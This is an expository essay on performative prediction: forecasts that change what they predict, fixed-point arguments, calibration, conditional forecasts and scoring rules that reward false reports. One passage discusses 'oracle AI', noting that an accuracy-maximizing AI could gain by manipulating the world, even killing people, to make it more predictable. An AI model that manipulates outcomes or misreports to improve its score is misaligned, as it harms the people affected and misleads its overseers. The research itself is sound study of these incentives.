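# Checking decisions about systems that respond to those decisions

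## What changes when a system responds to the decision being checked?

Checking a decision means asking whether the decider reasoned well about the system the decision concerns. Most methods of checking assume that this system does not respond to the decision or the decider. An astronomer's prediction of an eclipse has no influence on the moon, so anyone can check it by watching the sky. But markets, traffic and other people do respond. Prices can move when a central bank publishes its outlook, drivers change roads when a service announces which one is clear, and an employer treats an applicant according to what the employer expects the applicant to do later. In such cases the decision, the forecast or the decider's known habits help cause the outcome, and a check that ignores them may approve reasoning that fails.

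In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that an authoritative economic forecast would itself cause economic activity that altered the outcome it predicted. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) begins by recounting his argument, then surveys the field of the same name, which studies predictions that influence what they predict. Decision theorists find the same structure in puzzles about agents whose choices somebody has foreseen, and logicians find it in programs that prove theorems about their own code.

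### The basic terms

An *agent* is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm or a program. Its *environment* is whatever the actions affect. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the standard formal version. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The environment is a function that assigns a probability to each possible next percept, given the history so far and the latest action.

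A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, such as "brake whenever a pedestrian stands near the kerb", rather than a single act, such as braking at noon today. A *verifier* is whoever checks a piece of reasoning or a decision. The verifier may be an auditor, but it is often the deciding agent itself, checking its reasoning before it acts.

The *response rule* describes how the system responds to each decision, forecast or policy. For forecasts, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write it as y = R(ŷ), where ŷ is the forecast and y is the outcome after the forecast is released. R describes the system's behavior from the outside, so nobody in the system needs to have the rule in mind. If R gives the same outcome for every forecast, the system does not respond and ordinary checking applies. Otherwise, a verifier also needs to know something about R to tell whether ŷ is right.

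### Two roads

Suppose 1,000 drivers travel every morning by one of two roads, A and B, and a trip takes 10 + n/50 minutes on a road with n cars. Each morning 600 drivers choose A and 400 choose B, so the trip takes 22 minutes on A and 18 on B. A traffic service then correctly announces that B is faster. In response, 700 drivers take B, and the trip now takes 16 minutes on A and 24 on B.

| Announcement | Cars on A and B | Minutes on A and B | Average trip in minutes |
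|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 and 400 | 22 and 18 | 20.4 |
| "B is faster" | 300 and 700 | 16 and 24 | 21.6 |
| "Both roads take 20 minutes", if drivers then split evenly | 500 and 500 | 20 and 20 | 20.0 |

The announcement was *self-defeating*, meaning that it made itself false. A *self-fulfilling* forecast makes itself true, as when a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip, displays it prominently for that reason, and so gets the click. A forecast of equal times is a *fixed point*, a forecast that remains right after the system has responded to it, if it leads to the 500/500 split. A fixed point exists whenever the response rule is continuous, but we cannot tell from the formula for travel time whether the equal-times forecast is one. If drivers who hear "both roads take 20 minutes" go back to their habits, 600 of them take A and the forecast is off by two minutes on each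 road.

Simulated traffic does not settle at the even split on its own. In *Using microsimulation feedback for trip adaptation for realistic traffic in Dallas*, a planner moved trips to the faster of two routes, which could make that route the slower one in the next run, and the planner then moved trips back. The remedy was to re-route a smaller share of trips. *Realizing Wardrop Equilbria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009) reports similar swings on a freeway with a bypass, where drivers chose by the latest travel times and the two routes did not appear to approach equal times. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021) traces such swings to delays in the information and proposes, among other things, withholding it from some drivers.

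Whether a forecast comes true also depends on who hears it. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a two-road game in which an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. Populations of 50 software agents, all running on the same GPT language model, received a daily message naming the road that had been less crowded the day before. Their median travel time was 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many drivers would probably see the same information and switch to that road, only about 4 per cent of the agents took it, and travel time rose to 95 minutes. At a typical split of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 if it alone had switched, yet the pattern lasted for all 100 rounds.

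Six groups of 20 people who received the message and the warning averaged 61.8 minutes. The comparison is loose because the human and machine trials took place at different times and under different incentives. Two other model families also shifted in the same direction without settling on one road. Still, the prediction that many would switch was badly wrong among the GPT agents because of how they responded to it, so examining the wording of the warning and the layout of the roads would not have helped.

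### What a system can respond to

In the simplest case, a system responds to an act. For example, one driver who moves from A to B lengthens the trip on B by a fiftieth of a minute. The act comes first and causes the effect. Ordinary planning handles such effects, however large, as a chess player allows for the opponent's replies. The formal definition of an environment already covers them, since the latest action is one of its inputs.

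A system can also respond to a published forecast. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no causal power, from public ones, which can alter events. The service's tally of 600 and 400 does no harm while it is unpublished. A forecast can have an effect without reaching the people it is about, as long as somebody acts on it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes American school districts that predict each pupil's chance of graduating and spend extra resources on pupils whose chance looks low, which changes those pupils' prospects.

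Finally, a system can respond to an agent's way of deciding when others learn to anticipate it. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car that always drives carefully. Once such cars are common, other drivers learn their habits, from reading about them or from meeting others of the same type, and begin to cut them off and deny them right of way. Trips take much longer, and some of the safety that careful driving brought disappears. The other drivers are responding to the cars' policy rather than to any single careful manoeuvre.

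A system can respond to an expected act before it happens, even if it never does. For example, a government may announce that it will pay no relief to people who build on a floodplain, but people will build there anyway if they expect it to relent after a flood. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* uses this example to explain the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's argument that the public forms expectations of what policy-makers are likely to do. In an example on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an applicant for a security guard job faces an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. The applicant might gain from a theft that nobody could have foreseen, but won't get the job if the interviewer detects a standing readiness to steal.

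In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) draw a decision and the decision rule behind it as separate nodes in a diagram. If someone predicts the agent's decision, the arrow to the prediction starts at the rule. An outside intervention on the decision alone therefore doesn't change the prediction, but an intervention on the rule changes both the decision and the prediction.

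*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an extreme case, in which the environment simulates the agent after each action to find out whether it would have done the same had all its earlier rewards been zero. The environment gives a reward of +1 if so and −1 if not. Two agents with identical records up to that point can therefore receive opposite rewards, and a verifier with only the records could not tell why.

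### True, valid, successful

A verifier can check whether the belief behind the traffic service's decision was true, whether the inference was valid (meaning that the conclusion must hold if the premises do), and whether the choice turned out well. A true belief and a valid inference usually lead to a good outcome when nothing responds to the decision and chance plays no part, but they do not in the two-road example, where traffic responds to the decision.

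Suppose the service calculates that A takes 22 minutes and B takes 18, and that a driver who moves alone from A to B will need 18.02 minutes, saving almost four. The premises and conclusion are true, and the arithmetic is valid. But when the service announces that B is faster, 300 drivers move there, and the added traffic raises B's time to 24 minutes. Each driver who moved loses two minutes, and the average trip gets longer.

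A strict check of the inference would catch the faulty step from "a lone driver would gain" to "let us tell everybody", but repairing that step requires a premise about how many drivers will move. With the premise "hardly anyone will move", the argument for the announcement is valid, but that premise is false. Replacing it with "300 will move" gives an argument for saying nothing. Depending on how the argument is written, the fault is either a gap in the inference or a false belief, and the verifier needs the response rule to find it in both cases.

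A mistaken belief or forecast can also lead to a good outcome. A stubborn driver who wrongly believes that A has been the faster road all month ignores the announcement and arrives after 16 minutes, sooner than anyone on B. In the school districts, making a forecast false may be the purpose of the programme, which works when a pupil whom the model expected to drop out gets help and graduates.

An accurate forecast can still lead to a bad result. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a bank that predicts a high risk of default and so charges the customer more interest, which makes default more likely. If the bank's forecast accounted for the effect of the higher interest, it would be correct, but the customer would be no better off. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that even when forecasts shape outcomes, one can always find forecasts that are *calibrated*,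 meaning their stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, but these forecasts are not always desirable.

### Agents outside and inside their environment

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two imaginary agents to explain why these difficulties are fundamental. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his mind, and his mind is not part of it. He can therefore treat the game as a function from button presses to results, consider the possible sequences of presses, and pick the one with the best result. Emmy lives inside the world she wants to change. She has no such function, because her choice is itself a fact about that world and only one of the alternatives will ever occur. She is smaller than her environment and cannot store a detailed model of it. She is also made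 of the same kind of parts as everything around her, so there may be copies of her, and she may change.

The best-known formal agent of Alexei's kind is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed as an ideal of general intelligence. It considers all computable environments, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as an agent that believes it acts from outside its environment, with a policy that nothing in the environment can overwrite.

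Alexei's game responds only to his acts. Emmy's world can also respond to her forecasts and her policy, because others can discover both, so she has to reason about herself. For example, if the traffic service wants to predict tomorrow's split, it has to account for experienced drivers, who have learned what it tends to announce and choose with that in mind. To predict what they will do, the service has to predict what they expect of it, which requires a model of its own policy. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about agents in general in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. They also point out the threat of an infinite regress, in which each agent predicts the other's prediction of its own prediction, and so on.

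An agent that predicts its own actions as well as its environment can still make mistakes. Wyeth and Hutter examined the most direct version, an AIXI that treats its own actions as part of the sequence it predicts. They proved that if an adversary picks the actions, its predictions can go wrong even in an environment that only returns each action as the next percept. It is not known whether it also learns badly when it picks the actions itself. Demski and Garrabrant show that self-knowledge can also do harm, because an agent able to prove things about its own choice may conclude that it should take five dollars instead of ten.

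A verifier may be in a better position than Emmy. According to MIRI's version of the essay, whoever states a decision problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, and can try different agents in its place. The agent itself can't view the problem this way. But the verifier loses this advantage if the system responds to the verdict. For example, a published audit of the traffic service becomes another message that drivers can respond to.

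### Why past data mislead

Suppose the service tests its forecast "B takes 18 minutes" on the records of 100 mornings before it publishes anything, and the forecast is exactly right on all 100. On the first morning with an announcement, the forecast is wrong by six minutes. Setting half the records aside for a final test, the usual precaution in statistics, would not have caught this error, because no driver heard an announcement on any of those 100 mornings.

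In the theory of performative prediction, θ stands for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises once the model is in use. A test on old records measures the model's average error on the old distribution, but its users will face its error on D(θ). The old records are a reliable guide to that error only if using the model leaves the distribution unchanged. New records don't solve this problem either. If the service fits its forecast to the morning with 300 cars on A and 700 on B, it will announce that A is faster, and the drivers may well switch back to A.

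Robert Lucas used the same idea to criticize the large economic models of his day. People's decision rules depend on what they expect of the government, so "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models," as he wrote in 1976 in a sentence that Marcellino and Salmon quote as the core of his critique. A model may fit decades of data under one policy and still be no guide to the next. Meulemans and colleagues make a related criticism of machine learning that reinforces whatever earned rewards before. It suits a stationary environment, but the presence of other learners makes the environment non-stationary.

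The usual kind of experiment does not show how a system will respond once a decision is applied to everyone. If the service privately tells one randomly chosen driver on A each morning to take B, that driver saves almost four minutes every time, but the result doesn't show what would happen if the service told everyone. Bell and colleagues describe the equivalent for the self-driving car. Each day the car picks at random between a careful and a more aggressive style, and other drivers treat it the same way because they don't know which style it is using. The careful days presumably come out ahead. That finding would be correct for careful driving among people who don't expect it, but it may not hold if the manufacturer makes every car careful every day and other drivers come to expect it.

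## Can a belief about a system that responds to it be correct?

Under a response rule R, a published forecast p is correct when R(p) = p, so a correct forecast exists exactly when R has a fixed point, which it does in many cases. The forecaster may still be unable to find a correct forecast, and an employer who pays for accuracy may give the forecaster a reason to announce a different one.

In 1928, Morgenstern concluded that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because published forecasts change outcomes, as *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* recounts. A forecaster could correct the forecast for this effect, but publishing the corrected forecast would also affect the outcome and require another correction, and so on. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls, replied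 that a public prediction can change people's behavior and still come true.

### The fixed-point argument

Grunberg and Modigliani modeled the market for a typical commodity. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) recounts that suppliers in their model base their price expectations partly on the public prediction P, so the actual price is p = R(P). If R is continuous and bounded, some prediction P* satisfies R(P*) = P* and so is correct once published. Both 1954 papers relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a topological result that covers any number of variables, but the proof for a single probability is short.

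Let p be the announced probability of an event, and let R(p) be its probability after the announcement. Both lie between 0 and 1. The gap d(p) = R(p) − p equals R(0) at p = 0, which cannot be negative, and R(1) − 1 at p = 1, which cannot be positive. If R is continuous, then d is too, so d must equal zero at some p from 0 to 1. At that point R(p) = p, so the announced probability is correct. On a graph, a curve drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge without lifting the pen must meet the diagonal.

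Suppose a strike has a 20 per cent chance if the newspapers put its chance at zero, and every ten points they add to the forecast raise the true chance by four points. Then a forecast of p makes the true chance R(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p. The correct forecast solves p = 0.2 + 0.4p, so p = 1/3. Repeatedly correcting the forecast also approaches this value. An announcement of 0 leads to a chance of 0.2, an announcement of 0.2 leads to 0.28, and the next steps are 0.312 and 0.3248. Each correction removes 60 per cent of the remaining distance to 1/3, but a forecaster who knows R can skip these steps by solving the equation.

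The strike has only one correct forecast because a change in the forecast always changes the strike's probability by a smaller amount. Other systems have several correct forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers who use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. In the example, the readers' response has fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 per cent, meaning that each of these forecasts is correct if the newspaper publishes it. If the newspaper starts at 55 per cent and keeps replacing its forecast with the probability that results, the forecast falls to 10 per cent, but if it starts at 65 per cent, it rises to 90. A verifier who finds that the 90 per cent forecast was accurate has therefore not shown that a run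 would have been likely without it.

### Objections to the argument

Critics of Simon's proof have called its use of continuous variables illegitimate, and have doubted that mathematics alone can establish facts about society, even facts about what is possible. Votes come in whole numbers, but this matters little if many people each respond at a slightly different point. In an electorate of 10,000, a whole number of votes can follow a continuous curve to within half a vote, so a forecast taken from the curve would miss by at most 0.005 percentage points. But it matters a great deal if everybody, or one powerful body, responds at a single threshold. On the second objection, the theorem proves only that a correct forecast exists if R is continuous. We can learn only by observation whether a given electorate's R is close to continuous.

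Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, continued Grunberg and Modigliani's inquiry in a model of general exchange under uncertainty. He found that, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. So even though a correct forecast exists in the simple one-price model, one may not exist for forecasters who use richer information.

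The forecaster also has to know R. Palacio-Vera points out that this requires knowing every equation of the model, including how far suppliers will believe the prediction, and that each degree of belief has a different correct forecast. In the strike example, suppose people turn out to be half as responsive as the forecaster assumed, so that R(p) = 0.2 + 0.2p. The correct forecast is then 1/4. If the forecaster announces 1/3, the true chance will be about 27 per cent. Palacio-Vera also describes a 1964 extension by Rothschild, who added public forecasts to the "cobweb" model of farm prices. The price settled down in shrinking cycles when forecasts were perfect and certain stability conditions held, but it never reached equilibrium when forecasts were imperfect.

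Palacio-Vera's own model drops the assumption that forecasters know how much the public believes them. It contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, and "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. People revise their expectations after each error. If hermits are a significant share of the group, a correct public prediction is possible whenever a correct private one is. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction is possible even where a correct private one is not. Whether a forecast of a bank run is correct therefore depends more on whether depositors believe it than on what the forecaster knows about the bank.

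### When no single forecast is correct

Thresholds can remove the fixed point altogether. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a stylized case from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policy-makers impose social distancing exactly when the announced probability of many infections is above 1/2, and distancing always works. Many infections then occur exactly when p is at most 1/2. After any forecast up to 1/2 they are certain, and after any higher forecast they are impossible. R jumps from 1 to 0 and passes over the diagonal without touching it. (An agent that always does the opposite of what it has predicted of itself would present the same problem to its own forecasts.)

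A forecaster can do better by randomizing. Suppose the forecaster flips a fair coin each time to choose between announcing 0.49 and 0.51. The average forecast is 0.50, and many infections follow half of the announcements, so the average forecast matches the frequency. But many infections follow every announcement of 0.49 and no announcement of 0.51. The forecasts therefore pass as correct only if the verifier treats 0.49 and 0.51 as practically the same.

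Juan Carlos Perdomo makes this choice of test explicit in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. Each case has features x, such as a pupil's school record. The forecaster issues a forecast p, possibly chosen at random, and the distribution of the outcome y can then depend on x and p in any way, including with sudden jumps. Publishing the forecast can change the outcome but not the features. A test is a function c(x, p) that assigns each case a weight, and the forecasts pass it if the average of c(x, p)(y − p) is within a small ε of zero. The test that gives every case the weight 1 compares the overall averages, as the 1954 papers did, and the coin-tossing forecaster passes it. The same forecaster fails a test that counts only forecasts of exactly 0.49.

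The forecaster does not know the response rule and can only publish forecasts and watch what happens. Perdomo reduces this problem to online calibration, which looks harder. In each round, a learner commits to a rule for turning features into forecasts. An opponent then picks the case and the outcome, knowing what the forecast will be. However the opponent plays, several known algorithms ensure that the sum of c(x, p)(y − p) grows more slowly than the number of rounds for every test in a given collection. A public that reacts to forecasts is one possible opponent, so the guarantee covers it. After n rounds, the forecaster keeps all n rules and picks one at random for each new case.

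One of these algorithms, K29, can limit its accumulated error even when an opponent chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast. For each candidate forecast p, it adds up its past errors (the outcome y minus the forecast), weighting each by how similar that past case and forecast are to the present case and p. A positive sum means that forecasts like p have been too low. If the sum is positive even at p = 1, the algorithm forecasts 1, and if it is negative even at p = 0, it forecasts 0. Otherwise it forecasts a p at which the sum is zero, which must exist because the sum changes continuously with p. Whatever outcome the opponent then chooses, the new error cannot reinforce the accumulated one. This is the same crossing argument as before, except that the continuity comes from how the algorithm weights its past errors, not from how the public responds.

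Perdomo's error bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all tests in a collection C at once:

average error ≤ Regret(n)/n + 4√((log|C| + log(1/δ))/n)

Here |C| is the number of tests, and Regret(n) is the algorithm's limit on the running sum. For K29 with tests that vary continuously with p, the first term is √(|C|/n). With ten tests and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.12 after 10,000 cases and 0.012 after a million. Earlier methods in performative prediction needed the response to be smooth, so they did not cover, for example, school districts that give extra help to every pupil below a fixed cut-off.

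So Morgenstern's denial was too strong, at least for forecasters who may randomize, who see many cases, and whose verifiers treat almost identical forecasts as the same. The coin-tosser in the Covid example would meet this standard if the two announcements were close enough together, but its forecasts would still not help a hospital decide whether to clear beds.

### Correct but uninformative

If an event's probability always equals the forecast, so that R(p) = p, every forecast is correct. The expected squared error after a forecast of p is p(1 − p). A forecaster who announces 0 or 1 has an expected squared error of zero and predicts every outcome. One who announces 1/2 gives the event a probability of 1/2 and has an expected squared error of 1/4, the maximum. A verifier who checks only calibration would rate both forecasters equally.

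Perdomo proves that the same can happen to forecasts that pass every continuous test. In his example, the event's probability is p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 1/2, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. No single forecast is correct, because the event's probability always differs from it by 0.01. If the forecaster picks 1/2 or 1/2 + α with equal probability, for a tiny α, the two errors have opposite signs. The average error weighted by a test c is then 0.005 × (c(1/2) − c(1/2 + α)), which approaches zero as α does if c is continuous. The forecasts pass, yet their expected squared error is about 1/4, practically the worst that any forecast can do here. A forecast of 0 or 1 would also be off by one percentage point, but its expected squared error would be only 0.01.

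Researchers in performative prediction call a model *performatively stable* if no rival would have a smaller average error on the data that arise while the model is in use. They call it *performatively optimal* if its average error on those data is smaller than any rival's average error on the data that the rival would bring about. When R(p) = p, every forecast is stable but only 0 and 1 are optimal. For yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, Perdomo shows that forecasts that pass a suitable set of tests are stable. No similar result holds for optimality. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that, in general, neither property implies the other.

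Confirming stability also takes less information than confirming optimality. A verifier can confirm stability using only the data produced under the model, by checking that refitting on them returns the same model. To confirm optimality, the verifier has to know how the world would respond to every alternative model. A company can therefore certify from its own records that its forecasts are stable, but not that they are the best it could have made.

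The smallest possible prediction error does not guarantee a good result. Some medical prediction models, like the lender's forecasts of default, remain accurate even when using them harms the people whose outcomes they predict.

### Conditional forecasts

Instead of randomizing, a forecaster can give a *conditional forecast*, which states the probability of the outcome for each way people might respond. Climate scientists do this when they project temperatures for several air pollution scenarios. In the Covid example of Boeken and colleagues, the forecaster announces that there will be many infections without social distancing and few with it. The policy-makers choose distancing because its forecast is better, and infections stay low. This conditional forecast is correct, although no correct forecast of infections existed in the original version of the example.

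The half of the forecast that assumed no distancing remains untested, because people did distance. Boeken and colleagues therefore call a conditional forecast *observationally correct* if it is right for every action that can occur after the forecast is released, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right for the actions that cannot occur.

Let A be whatever the forecast conditions on. They prove that a correct forecast exists in every system that fits a causal diagram if and only if A blocks every path of influence from the forecast to the outcome. The same condition is necessary and sufficient for the outcome's probabilities, given A, to be the same for every forecast in all such systems, a property they call *forecast-invariance*. Requiring only observational correctness does not weaken the condition.

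To prove this, first suppose that A blocks every path. Then the probabilities of the outcome given A do not depend on the forecast, so the forecaster can report them. Now suppose that A leaves some path unblocked. Then we can construct a system along that path in which every forecast is wrong, because the outcome follows one distribution unless the forecaster names that distribution for some action, in which case it follows another.

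In practice such paths are common. Some people will stay at home after reading an alarming forecast, whatever the government does, so conditioning on government policy removes only part of the forecast's influence. A correct forecast may still exist, as it does for the strike, but the diagram no longer guarantees it. Kehrenberg and colleagues make a similar point about the bank that predicts defaults. The bank could remove the effect of charging risky customers more by conditioning its forecasts on the interest rate. This would not help with customers who change their payment habits because they know that the model uses those habits to predict defaults.

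Conditioning forecasts on more detailed descriptions of what people do can leave the forecaster fewer ways to influence the outcome, but it adds more cases to consider. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) describes a professor who asks for a forecast of lunch at each nearby restaurant without saying what he would order there, so the forecaster could still influence his choice of dish. Hudson shows that a search by repeated halving can find the best of many detailed options with a number of comparisons that grows only as the logarithm of the number of options, so a thousand options would take about ten comparisons.

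A conditional prediction can also leave out what people wanted to know. The traffic service in the two-road example could announce that a road with n cars takes 10 + n/50 minutes. This is true however drivers react, but a driver choosing between the roads still has to guess how many cars each will have.

### Why paying for accuracy can fail

So far the question has been whether a correct forecast exists. A forecaster also needs a reason to report it, and the usual way to supply one is a *scoring rule*, which pays or grades the forecaster once the outcome is known. A rule is *proper* if forecasters expect their best score from reporting what they believe, and *strictly proper* if any other report has a worse expected score. The Brier rule, for example, charges the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.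 When the event has a fixed probability q, the expected charge for reporting p is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term measures how wrong the report is, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. The forecaster controls only the first term, so the best strategy is to report honestly.

If the event responds to the forecast, q becomes R(p), so the forecaster controls both terms through the choice of p. For the strike, where R(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p, the terms are as follows.

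| Report p | True chance R(p) | Charge for error | Charge for unpredictability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 1/2 | 0.400 | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.400 |

The total is 0.2 + 0.2p², which is lowest at p = 0, so 0 is the best report. A forecaster who announces 0 knows that the strike has a 20 per cent chance and still expects a better score than an honest colleague. The low forecast makes the strike less likely and so easier to predict, and this gain outweighs the penalty for being wrong. In the terms used above, 1/3 is stable and 0 is optimal, so the Brier rule rewards a false report here.

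The result generally holds for other numbers too. Near a correct forecast, a misreport of size e adds an error penalty proportional to e², but it normally changes the event's unpredictability in proportion to e. For small e the second effect is larger, so some small misreport improves the expected score. Under the Brier rule, the exceptions are events whose correct forecast is exactly 1/2, where unpredictability is at its peak and hardly changes, and cases where a small change in the forecast has no first-order effect on the event's probability.

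Oesterheld and colleagues prove two general versions of this. For every strictly proper scoring rule and every forecast short of complete certainty, there is a system where that forecast is the only fixed point but a false report scores better. If the response rule is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, then with probability 1 no report short of certainty is both correct and best-scoring.

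They also show that, under the Brier rule with two outcomes, the best-scoring report misses the true probability by at most the steepness of the response times the report's distance from 1/2. For the strike, this limit is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which equals the error of reporting 0. They also generated 1,000 random linear response rules with five outcomes. In the 948 runs that finished, the best-scoring report was on average 0.10 from the true probabilities in straight-line distance. A forecaster who has little influence and wants the best score will therefore lie only a little, though the error may still be too large for a user who needs precise odds.

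Paying an expert for accuracy can favor the worse of several correct forecasts, or none of them. In the bank-run example, the expected Brier charge is 0.09 for both correct forecasts, 10 per cent and 90 per cent, so an expert who cared only about the score would have no reason to prefer the one that spares the bank. Oesterheld and colleagues and Hudson both worry about this problem for "oracle AI", a proposal to restrict powerful AI systems to making predictions in the hope that this would keep them safe. A system that maximized its accuracy would have an incentive to make the world more predictable. Since dead people are more predictable than living ones, as Hudson remarks, this could give it a reason to kill people.

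### Repairs for plain forecasts

If the event has only two outcomes, a better scoring rule can help. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, given a limit on how steeply the system responds, one can design a proper rule whose best-scoring report is as close to the truth as desired. Under this rule, the stakes grow exponentially with the forecast, so accuracy matters far more at some probabilities than at others. With the strike's slope of 0.4, a permitted error of 0.01 makes the stakes near a probability of 2/3 about 110 times those near 1/2, and a permitted error of 0.001 raises the ratio above 10²⁰. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this exponential imbalance in some form. Nobody could therefore use one to pay a human expert, and a machine trained on it might predict badly where the stakes are low.

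With three or more outcomes, even this is impossible. If we know only a limit on how steeply the system responds, no proper rule can bring the error below a certain level, which is proportional to the influence when the influence is small. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation of two-outcome events, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids the problem in a model where audits are available.

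Another approach is to stop the forecaster from considering its own influence when it chooses a report. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a procedure that treats the current probability of the event as given, chooses the best report for it, observes the new probability, and repeats. For the strike, this produces the sequence 0, 0.2, 0.28 and so on, approaching 1/3. They show that prediction markets also end up close to a fixed point if each trader is small, because a small trader has little influence on the published odds. Which fixed point such a process reaches depends on where it starts, and no one steers it toward or away from the bank run.

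### Repairs for conditional forecasts

Conditional forecasts create their own incentive to lie, as Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm pointed out in 2010. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from theirs, a decision-maker wants an event to happen and can choose between two actions. The first gives it a 50 per cent chance and the second 25 per cent. If the expert reports both numbers honestly, the decision-maker takes the first action and the expert's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25. If the expert says 20 per cent for the first action instead, the decision-maker takes the second, and the expected score falls to about 0.19. No record of outcomes can expose the lie, because nobody took the first action.

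Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules sometimes reward a false forecast even about the action that does occur. They construct a system that takes an easily predicted action only if the expert misstates that action's probabilities in one particular way, and a hard-to-predict action otherwise. A slightly false forecast for the easy action then scores better than a true forecast for the hard one. This holds even when conditioning has removed all of the forecast's influence on the outcome, so a correct forecast can exist without the expert having an incentive to report it.

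The simplest remedy is to pay the expert according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker. Boeken and colleagues note that this aligns the expert's interests with the decision-maker's but leaves the expert free to misstate probabilities as long as the right action follows. They therefore add a bonus for accuracy, a strictly proper score scaled down so that it can never outweigh the difference in value between two actions. In the example above, the actions differ by 0.25 in the chance of success, so the bonus must be worth less than 0.25. With a bonus of at most 0.2, the expert earns 0.65 on average by being honest and about 0.41 by telling the lie. The method requires the decision-maker to be able to write down what counts as a good outcome and to know in advance a minimum difference in value between the actions.

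Hudson avoids having to specify what is good by using at least two experts. Each expert's score is their own accuracy minus the others' average, so the scores add up to zero. An expert therefore gains nothing by steering the decision toward an easy question, because it is equally easy for the others. Suppose the decision-maker goes by the most favorable forecast for each action, and one expert says 20 per cent for the first action while the other honestly says 50. The decision-maker takes the first action. The liar's expected Brier penalty is 0.34 and the honest expert's is 0.25, so the liar's expected score is −0.09. If both experts lie, each can gain 0.09 by switching to the truth.

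Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this game the decision-maker takes the best action and the experts honestly report the probabilities of its outcomes. He also shows that only zero-sum scores achieve this while treating all outcomes, actions and experts alike. Forecasts about the rejected actions may remain somewhat inaccurate unless the decision-maker randomizes among them.

Hudson trained models in a simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained in the ordinary way became most accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, because the models influenced that choice. Their accuracy across all actions rose early and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's benefit stopped growing. Models trained on the zero-sum score kept improving on both measures. However, the theorems assume that all experts know the true probabilities, so they do not cover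 experts who might disagree honestly because they have different information. Hudson has also tested the method only in this toy setting.

The last repair removes the second term of the Brier charge, the unpredictability of the event, which caused the trouble. Boeken and colleagues propose estimating that term and subtracting it. If n outcomes follow the same forecast f and the event happens in a share s of them, the expert pays (s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1). On average, this equals the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability. In the strike example, the honest report of 1/3 now costs 0 on average and the report of 0 costs 0.04. The method also works for conditional forecasts, and it doesn't require forecast-invariance as long as an observationally correct forecast exists. It needs at least two outcomes per action to make the payment right on average, so it can work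 for a school district with thousands of pupils but not for a pollster who forecasts a single election.

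## Can an agent predict its own choice while it is still choosing?

An agent can usually predict its own choice while it is still choosing, but for one kind of agent, any prediction it receives will be wrong, even its own. An agent that predicts its own act always knows the prediction before it acts, so it can make the prediction false. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about a separate question, whether an agent should hold such predictions while it deliberates.

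### The agent that does the opposite

Suppose a lamp is wired to two keys, marked "on" and "off". Someone presses a key to predict whether the lamp will be lit a minute later. If they press "on", the circuit keeps the lamp dark, and if they press "off", it lights the lamp. Every prediction is false because this response rule swaps the only two outcomes and so has no fixed point.

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, calls such a machine a counterpredictive device. She asks what would happen if the intelligence that Laplace imagined, which knows the position and momentum of every particle and can calculate the entire future of a deterministic world, tried to predict what the device will do. If the intelligence has to reveal its prediction to the device, the prediction will be wrong, even though the intelligence knows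 the circuit perfectly. Revealing the prediction is one of the causes of what the lamp does, so representing the outcome interferes with it.

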